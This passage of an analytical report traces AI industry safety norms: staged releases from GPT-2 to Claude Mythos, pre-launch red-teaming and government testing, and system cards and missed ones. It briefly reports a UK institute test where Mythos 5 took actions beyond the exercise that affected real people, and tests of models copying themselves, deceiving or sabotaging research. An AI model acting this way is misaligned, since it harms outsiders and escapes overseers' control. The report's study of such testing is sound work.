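Many AI researchers disliked the idea. Some thought GPT-2 was only a small advance on earlier models, so withholding it made no sense. Others suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, especially since it was raising money at the time and had shown the model to journalists before showing it to other scientists. Several of Shevlane's interviewees said that preventing misuse was a job for governments, or that someone else would build the same thing anyway.

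The best objection to withholding GPT-2 was that researchers cannot find a model's flaws, or build defenses against it, if they cannot use it. Zellers said that OpenAI had offered his group only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version, so the group built Grover instead. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access. Withholding the model therefore caused some of the replication that defeated the policy. One researcher at a large academic lab doubted that openness would have helped, and told Shevlane that giving everybody early nuclear technology would not have produced great defenses against nuclear weapons. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that released models help with detection, but noted that they also help abusers and that detectors can fail.

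In 2019, researchers still believed their peers thought they should be open with their work, a belief Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. Leahy described the prevailing rule as "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

### GPT-3 and the move to an interface

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, in a paper in May 2020. In June it offered access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and get text back without ever holding the weights. The company started with a private test group, reviewed each application before it could go live, and could cut off anyone who used the model for spam or harassment. OpenAI was now staging release by groups of users instead of model sizes, and it could reverse a release that turned out to be a mistake.

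The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell it. OpenAI (2020) openly acknowledged the commercial motive. The first reason it gave for offering an API instead of publishing the weights was that the revenue would pay for its research. The second was that the models were too large for most organizations to run themselves, and the third was that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in September 2020 OpenAI announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in its own products (OpenAI, 2020).

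Shevlane's interviews suggest a less planned history. Researchers at OpenAI built the API around January 2020 so that their colleagues could experiment with the model. People noticed only afterward that it might be good enough to sell, and that a product would please Microsoft. An employee on the policy team saw the API as completing what OpenAI had started with GPT-2.

OpenAI had both motives for withholding the weights, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more. Commercial motives don't explain well why OpenAI held back GPT-2, which it was not selling and eventually gave away. The reviews are some evidence that safety still counted in 2020, because they slowed customers and turned some away. But OpenAI no longer planned for the stages to end in publication. It spoke of broadening access over time, and in later years it published the weights of models such as CLIP, which matches images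 with captions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, while selling access to its flagship language models. Safety concerns probably helped shape the API, but revenue is the more likely reason the arrangement lasted, because restricting access now earned money.

It also gave rivals a reason to imitate, because customers now supplied the outside reward from the two-company example. Cohere and AI21 trained similar models, sold access through APIs and adopted usage rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that AI21's name in its own terms of use often linked to OpenAI's charter, presumably because somebody had copied the text.

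GPT-3's size also protected the arrangement by making the model hard to copy. Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2, later helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that tried to replicate GPT-3 so that researchers with few resources could study it. Google's free computing was no longer enough, and then a global chip shortage delayed the hardware that another sponsor had ordered. By February 2022 the group had published a model about one-ninth the size of GPT-3. There was still no open copy of the full model nearly two years after OpenAI's paper, although the employee who had called GPT-2's staging symbolic had expected the lead to last a year at best.

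### Leaks, open weights and chatbots

Staged release first broke down with image generators. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman, who was lead author of the GPT-2 report and had since moved to Hugging Face, thought that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so 12 days was too short to learn much. Stability AI had intended to publish the weights anyway, so the leak only shortened the time for study before they became public.

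Other developers published large models on principle. EleutherAI released everything it made, and more than 1,000 researchers built the open language model BLOOM. Meta let researchers download OPT-175B, which had as many weights as GPT-3. A company that staged its release could no longer assume that the public had no similar model.

Solaiman charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that restricting access to language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion weights were usually open, while large companies, especially Google and DeepMind, tended to close their strongest ones. The timing fits the idea that GPT-2 set an example. But models also became far more expensive and valuable in those years, so companies would have had good reason to guard them even without GPT-2. Solaiman's charts also cover only prominent models.

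In November 2022, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone who signed up. The release had some earlier stages, since developers had already been using closely related models through the API. By the following March, Microsoft and Google had opened rival chatbots through waiting lists. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) defended its general approach as "iterative deployment", which meant releasing increasingly capable models and learning from what happened. It argued that laboratory tests cannot reveal every use, and that keeping the weights private had let it work with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers from using its models.

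That is a real benefit, and GPT-2's release offered nothing like it. Even so, staged release had weakened. In 2019 OpenAI waited months between small steps so that outsiders could study the model and prepare. By 2023 each step was a new product, and OpenAI was learning about risks mainly from the same public that was exposed to them. The change came when companies that delayed would have lost customers and perhaps their lead.

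### Mythos and the return of restricted access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company said AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported. Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, a program for using the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organizations had access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and in June it invited about 150 more organizations.

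Comparisons with GPT-2 followed quickly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said the approach came "right out of OpenAI's early playbook", and InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion about whether the restriction was mostly marketing. The two cases are also linked through Clark, who tried to talk Leahy out of publishing in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. But the danger was much better documented this time. OpenAI had worried about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic reported that Mythos had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the announcement was surely good publicity, but the company could have had publicity without keeping its best model off the market.

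The general release came on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, and was staged by both user group and function. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that the public version, Fable 5, runs on the same underlying model as a new restricted version, Mythos 5, but passes risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model. The safeguards were deliberately broad at first, so some harmless scientific questions also went to the weaker model. Existing Mythos users, including cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, got Mythos 5 with some safeguards removed.

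OpenAI seems to have copied Anthropic after either one week or one month, depending on whether one counts its first similar restriction or its first on a similarly capable model. In mid-April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security-related requests, and offered it only to vetted users. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic’s Mythos With GPT-5.4-Cyber Launch* described this as "applying a similar logic". On May 7, a month after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said the model was roughly on par with Mythos.

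But OpenAI probably did not design its access program in a week. Circlo, a minor technology site, reported that the program, Trusted Access for Cyber, had begun in February, two months before Mythos. OpenAI had also suggested the idea behind the program in its 2024 comment, which proposed giving infrastructure providers early access to models so that they could strengthen their defenses. Mythos may have sped up the launch of GPT-5.4-Cyber, but it probably did not inspire the program.

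OpenAI also advertised its wider access. It planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and TechRadar thought the company was trying to present Anthropic's narrow access as a disadvantage. This competition over how many people to admit could weaken the restriction even if both companies keep it in name. By June Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement, with a guarded model for the public and a more permissive one for vetted users. If either company copied the other's design, the evidence supports Anthropic copying OpenAI at least as strongly as the reverse.

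Google joined Glasswing as a launch partner and offered Mythos to the program's members through its cloud service. So Google took part in Anthropic's restriction, but this is not evidence that it restricted a model of its own in response.

Anthropic widened access after nine weeks, much sooner than the nine months OpenAI took with GPT-2, a far less dangerous model. Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, and it may have finished them by June. But a comparable model from OpenAI had reached vetted users a month earlier, so each further week of waiting would have added less safety and put more business at risk. Government orders began to limit some releases later that June, which makes it harder to tell from later launches what the companies would have done by choice.

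## How testing by red teams became routine before launch

Anthropic held back Mythos because testing had shown that the model was unusually good at hacking. A company needs that kind of information before deciding how to release any model, and red-teaming is one of the main ways to get it. Both pledges covered red-teaming, so it is a better test than staged release of whether a signed text makes a practice last.

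Companies typically give testers a nearly finished model days or weeks before launch. Some testers try to get past its safeguards, for instance by persuading it to help with a weapon. Others measure what it can do with the safeguards off by giving it tasks in hacking or biology. Strictly speaking, this second kind of work is capability evaluation rather than red-teaming, but companies usually organize and report the two together. The testers may be employees, contractors, specialist firms, academics or government scientists.

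What red teams can find depends on their access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which includes a survey that ranks access by level. At the lowest level, testers use the ordinary interface with its filters on. The next levels are the same interface with filters off, and then a "helpful-only" model, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. At the highest levels, testers can retrain the model or work directly with its internals. Testing through the ordinary interface mostly shows how good the safeguards are, while testing a helpful-only model shows what an attacker could do after defeating them.

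Testers also need time to build tools and learn how a particular model behaves. An attack that fails on the first day may work after two weeks of refinement.

Outside testers normally cannot delay a launch. They report to the company, and its executives decide whether to go ahead. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it, and the Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

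### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from American war games during the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side. Planners rarely think of everything an enemy might try, so the games assigned other people to think like the enemy. By the early 1970s the US military was applying the same idea to its computers by having experts try to break into them. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) got into Pentagon networks with publicly available tools.

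Microsoft formed a red team for AI in 2018, at first mainly to look for security flaws. The outside groups that studied GPT-2 in 2019 did something similar for language models, although OpenAI had already published the model's smallest version before those groups reported. In 2022, three AI companies described their own red-team exercises.

In February 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Ethan Perez reported using one language model to write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive answers, of which they found tens of thousands. In April, OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 2 described how outside experts had probed the image generator before the company widened access. In August, Anthropic researchers led by Deep Ganguli published 38,961 attacks that paid crowdworkers had made on its models. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, but the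 other kinds showed no clear trend with size.

Only OpenAI's exercise was a test before launch. DeepMind and Anthropic were studying research models that they were not about to release. Perez was also an author of the Anthropic study, which is some evidence that the practice spread from one company to another. But all three companies could have borrowed it from computer security, so shared professional training explains its spread at least as well as imitation of a rival.

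With GPT-4, these experiments came closer to setting a standard for the industry. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk examined it. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and concluded that the early versions it tried could not. This result was only partly reassuring, because the team did not have the final version and could not retrain the model. The same team tested Anthropic's Claude before its launch in March 2023.

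### What the White House pledge added

At least five of the seven companies that signed the White House pledge in July 2023 already had red teams. OpenAI and Anthropic had used outside testers before a launch, and Microsoft's team was five years old. In the week of the pledge, Google publicly described its AI red team, and Meta released Llama 2, reporting that more than 350 people had taken part in red-teaming it. There is less evidence for Amazon and Inflection.

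So the pledge mostly recorded an existing practice. Government pressure may still have influenced the companies before they signed. In May 2023, on the day the chief executives of four companies visited the White House, officials announced that several developers would let hackers attack their models at a public conference in August. Google and Meta may have had the government in mind when they described their testing in July. But Meta can hardly have organized 350 testers in response to a pledge that it signed three days after the release.

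The pledge extended the practice. According to the White House text, the companies would use both internal and external testers for every major release it covered, and would disclose their red-teaming procedures. The text also called robust red-teaming essential for building successful products. This is a fairly good commercial reason to keep testing, because a chatbot that insults customers or leaks their data is bad for business. It is a weaker reason to look for dangers most customers will never encounter, such as help with a biological weapon.

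The text set no minimum for the number of testers, their time or their level of access. A company could arguably have claimed to comply after giving one outside expert the ordinary interface for an afternoon. As Schelling's poison gas example would suggest, the companies agreed to test without ever agreeing on how much testing was enough.

### Agreements with government testing institutes

Governments also provided outside testers. The UK founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the US created a similar body, now known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI made testing agreements with the US body in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson described the agreements as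 "ongoing" in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from its parent agency, NIST, said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

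The American agreements survived a change of government and spread to more companies. They probably survived because testing for hacking and weapons risks also serves national security, which the new administration cared about more than AI safety in general. The burden on a company is also small compared with the benefit of good relations with Washington.

The public has learned less from the testing, however. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In *CAISI Letter*, US senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. He noted that the order set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities and let the director of the NSA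 decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The institute had not resumed publishing by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. Two former officials said the administration had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

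The British institute has been more open, even about tests that went wrong. On August 4, 2026, it reported that it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice until it later changed it, and that Anthropic's safeguards for public models were off. The report embarrassed both the company and the institute, so its publication is good evidence that the institute could publish unwelcome results.

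But the British institute depends on companies choosing to give it access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic left it out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The reason seems to have been political. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, described a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until the US had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies". The administration reportedly dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

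The five-week dispute complicates the idea that outside enforcement makes norms last. Anthropic had kept up the practice for years without any legal duty, and the practice lapsed because a government pressured the company to stop. Whether outside pressure protects a safety practice depends on what the government applying it wants.

NIST's announcement describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements", and nothing in it suggests that CAISI can block a launch. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to halt Anthropic's Fable 5, which had already been released. In August, the White House finalized a separate voluntary framework for testing models but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

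### What happened to testing time

The clearest evidence that testing became less thorough comes from OpenAI, because people involved in its tests talked to reporters. In May 2024, the company launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post story that OpenAI rushed its internal testing through in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams.

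The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that shortened testing had become a pattern. OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one of them called the change "reckless". Semafor and City AM both linked the cuts to competition.

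OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not dispute in either reply that the testing periods had become shorter.

The efficiency argument has some merit. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, and a company that has tested five similar models does not need to start from scratch with the sixth. OpenAI was also releasing models much more often than in 2023, so each one was a smaller step from the last. But automation helps most with dangers people have already thought of. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers given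 only a week would have missed them, unless they had learned to look for them sooner.

OpenAI may also have given up less than it seems by testing GPT-4 for six months. When it finished training the model in August 2022, it had not yet launched ChatGPT, and no rival was selling a comparable chatbot. By the time it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, several were. The pledge came between the two launches, so if signing it had protected the depth of testing, OpenAI should have tested GPT-4o at least as thoroughly as GPT-4. Growing competition fits the decline in testing much better.

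The public learned about GPT-4o's week of testing roughly two months after the launch, and only because insiders spoke up. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that even when companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the testers had looked for. Similar evidence is missing for most of OpenAI's rivals, perhaps because they kept testing for longer or because their employees were more discreet.

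### Outside testing of 2026 models

The AI Safety Index survey provides more systematic evidence. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about outside testing of their most capable public model and combined the answers with published documents, up to June 3, 2026. It could confirm outside testing before launch at four of the nine companies.

| Model | Outside testers named | Longest continuous access for any tester | Highest level of access |
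|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | US and UK institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only model |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Filters off |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute | No answer | No answer |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and three others | No answer | Helpful-only model |

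Most of the firms in the table specialize in one kind of risk. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio for biological dangers and Irregular for hacking ability. Anthropic did not answer the survey's questions on time and level of access, but its system card shows that the UK institute studied a pre-release version and could read the model's full written reasoning.

Of the other five companies, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM 5. The system card for xAI's Grok 4.1 did not specify any, and the institute found no public mention of any for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. These four companies may have had outside testing that they did not disclose. Still, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, which listed external red-teaming as an existing best practice. The four companies with confirmed testing all had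 red teams before July 2023. Having a red team early therefore predicts outside testing better than signing the commitments does, although these four are also among the richest and most closely watched companies in the group.

The survey's figure of two to three weeks does not show that OpenAI reversed the cuts, even though it is longer than the few days in the Financial Times report. The survey figure is the longest access that any one tester received, whereas the newspaper's sources described what some testers received, so both could be true of the same launch. Even the longest access for GPT-5.5 was much shorter than the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4.

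In other respects, OpenAI's testing has become more thorough. The Alignment Research Center did not get the final version of GPT-4 in 2023, but outside testers of GPT-5.5 got both early versions and the final candidate for launch. The UK institute also saw prototype safeguards and the reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests. METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked capacity and had already begun a longer, recurring assessment of OpenAI's systems. If new models keep appearing every few months, such assessments may be more useful than a short burst of tests before each launch.

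Some slow and expensive tests have become rarer. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how well the groups do on a dangerous task such as planning laboratory work with a virus. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and the Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomized trial from OpenAI since GPT-5. Skipping a trial for a small upgrade is reasonable, but a company that treats every model as a small upgrade could go a long time without running one.

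Companies have partly made up for shorter testing by paying outsiders to attack models after launch. Transformer reported that, in 2024, OpenAI's reward program for people who found flaws excluded problems with its models. In April 2026 the company opened a two-month program that offered $25,000 for the first method of getting GPT-5.5 to answer five forbidden biology questions. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a similar discovery. These programs are an improvement, but they find weaknesses only after the public has the model.

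The independence of outside testers is harder to judge than their access. OpenAI named only the two government institutes and METR as testers without financial ties to it. It offers to pay all its testers and says payment never depends on the results, and Google says much the same. Even so, a small firm that hopes for more work has a reason not to be too harsh. Meta's list of outside testers includes Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025.

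The companies also control much of what the public hears. OpenAI's testers may publish what they find in a released model, but they need approval to publish results from before launch. METR published one such report and said that OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions. Google published only its own summaries of what its testers found. The Future of Life Institute found no mention by any of the nine companies of independent experts checking the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities.

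By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported continuing doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argued that access alone does not make the results useful. Timing also matters, because a test that finishes just before the public launch comes too late to address risks from use inside the company. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after many teams inside the company were already using the model, whereas Meta finished its outside tests of Muse Spark before broad internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous inside the company, because it might copy itself outside the company or sabotage research.

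## How system cards spread, and when companies skipped them

The public learns about most red-teaming from the system card a company publishes with its model. A missing card is much easier to notice than rushed testing, yet companies skipped or delayed cards in 2025 and 2026, sometimes for their best models.

### From two pages to two hundred

System cards began as a response to biased software. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a "model card" of one or two pages with every model they release. It described how Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The developers' documentation had given little warning, so people discovered the problem only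 after the systems were in use.

The proposed card started with basic facts about the model and the uses its developers intended or advised against. It then covered the conditions likely to affect the model, the measures of performance, the testing and training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and combinations of those groups, because a model can do well on women overall and on dark-skinned people overall but badly on dark-skinned women. They did not ask companies to reveal trade secrets, and they accepted that some might be unable to describe their training data fully. They thought developers would have a reason to publish cards because customers could use them to compare models.

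Most of these researchers worked at Google, but OpenAI soon took up the idea. In its 2019 model card for GPT-2, OpenAI credited their paper, described where the training text came from, and warned against any use that required the model's output to be true.

In February 2022, Meta published what it called a system card, which explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Such a product combines several models with other software, so a card for any one model would not explain what users see. Two months later, OpenAI published its card for DALL-E 2 and wrote that both model cards and system cards had inspired it, which is unusually clear evidence of imitation.

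But OpenAI used the format differently. Its DALL-E 2 card concentrated on how people might misuse the image generator. Its GPT-4 card, from March 2023, was about 60 pages long and compared an early version's dangerous answers with the launch version's refusals. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training data, citing competition and safety. Readers therefore learned much more about the model's dangers than they would have from a 2018-style card, but much less about how OpenAI had built it.

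Cards have continued to grow. Workroom Productions (2026), which writes for software testers, compared two of Anthropic's. The card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, had six pages of assessments and benchmarks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had more than 200 pages, covering deployment risks, honesty and evasion, the model's responses to an irritating repetitive prompt, and a psychologist's analysis. The 2018 template had no sections on most of these subjects. The comparison exaggerates the growth, because the Claude 3.5 document was an addendum to a longer card for Claude 3.

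The subject has changed even at companies with a weaker record on safety. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is organized around malicious use and loss of control, with further tests of hacking, manipulation, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns system cards into trading cards.

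### Cards before the White House pledge

| Company | Early card | Before or after the pledge of July 21, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model card for GPT-2, 2019 | Before |
| Google | Model cards for two image-recognition services, November 2019 | Before |
| Meta | System card for Instagram's feed, February 2022, and a model card for the language model OPT-175B, May 2022 | Before |
| Amazon | "Service cards" for three AI services, November 2022 | Before |
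| Anthropic | Model card for Claude 2, July 11, 2023 | Ten days before |
| xAI | Model card for Grok-1, November 2023 | After, but xAI had not signed |

Some of these companies may have published even earlier cards for minor models, but that would not change the pattern. At least five of the seven original signatories were publishing cards before they promised to. The pledge might have prompted the first card only at Anthropic, since its chief executive had visited the White House in May.

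The White House pledge probably had more effect on what went into a card. It required companies to report on safety evaluations and adversarial testing. OpenAI had just reported on both in its GPT-4 card, so the other companies seem to have pledged to do roughly the same.

The practice also spread to companies that made no such promise. Free Systems lists 28 cards from nine developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Some of this spread may reflect an industry convention rather than a safety norm. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, calls every model's description page a model card, so a developer that publishes weights there will have a "card" even if it has not tested the model.

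### Four launches without a matching card

| Release | Available from | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | Never published |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
| Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 12, 2026 | Card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 19, 2026 | 7 days |

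Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini said the release had no card because it was "experimental". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

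Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, asked Google about the missing report. On April 2 a spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

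The card that appeared two weeks later was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The card lacked key results, such as those of red-teaming for help with biological weapons. Bankston suspected that Google either had not finished its tests or had decided to withhold the results until it released the model to all its users. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation, since it promised one detailed report per model family, after general availability. If that was the policy, Google could postpone the report for as long as it called the model a preview.

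Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that a group of British lawmakers had accused the company in August of violating the Seoul commitments, in a letter that PauseAI published. Google could argue that the White House and Seoul texts both call for public reporting but set no date for it. That defense is fairly weak, since people had been using the model for three weeks before they could read anything about its risks.

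Three weeks after Google's launch, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) said that the model "is not a frontier model" and would not get one. AI researchers complained that the company was lowering its standards. OpenAI had a point, because its reasoning models were stronger on many benchmarks, and two days later OpenAI (2025) published a full card for the newest of them, o3 and o4-mini. But it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though below OpenAI's limit for release. Without a card, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had come closer to that limit.

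Whether releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card broke the White House pledge depends on the version. The July 2023 text, which OpenAI signed, covered GPT-4.1 because it was surely more powerful than GPT-4. The September revision would not have covered it, because OpenAI already had a stronger model. In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, still without a card, even though far more people would now use it.

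xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The company does not seem to have given a reason. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. The omission drew more attention because Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X the day before the launch. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, complained that there was no information about any safety tests and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. According to Futurism, Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that customarily publish cards. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's decision "reckless".

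### Google's Deep Think update

In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before it answers, without publishing a new card. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, objected. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

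A Google spokesperson told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations and confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that users had therefore spent seven days using a frontier model that Google had neither announced nor documented.

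The dates are right. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) confirms the February 19 release, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is from the same month. The claim about the underlying model is a plausible inference but not established, and the group worded it cautiously. The score jump is weaker evidence than it looks, because longer reasoning alone raises scores. The previous version of Deep Think had already reached about 45% in late 2025.

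Google's practice was inconsistent. In August 2025 it gave Deep Think a separate card, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Three months later, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) treated Deep Think as an optional setting of the main model, which fits what the spokesperson said. But Google should publish new tests when a mode nearly doubles its score in about three months, whether or not the underlying model is new. Google did publish the *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which explains how it measured the mode's performance on benchmarks.

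The lapse was smaller than the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro in that far fewer people had access. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* describes the update as available to Ultra subscribers and, through early API access, to some researchers, engineers and companies.

### Whether criticism worked as a sanction

On Bicchieri's definition, people follow a social norm partly because they expect reproach if they break it. Companies that skipped cards drew plenty of reproach from journalists, researchers, lawmakers and their rivals' employees. Barak's complaint is particularly good evidence of a norm, because he appealed to what other companies customarily do and mentioned no pledge. But criticizing a competitor is easy, and his own employer, OpenAI, had skipped the card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. It had also published the card for Deep Research, its tool for writing long reports, weeks after releasing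 the tool.

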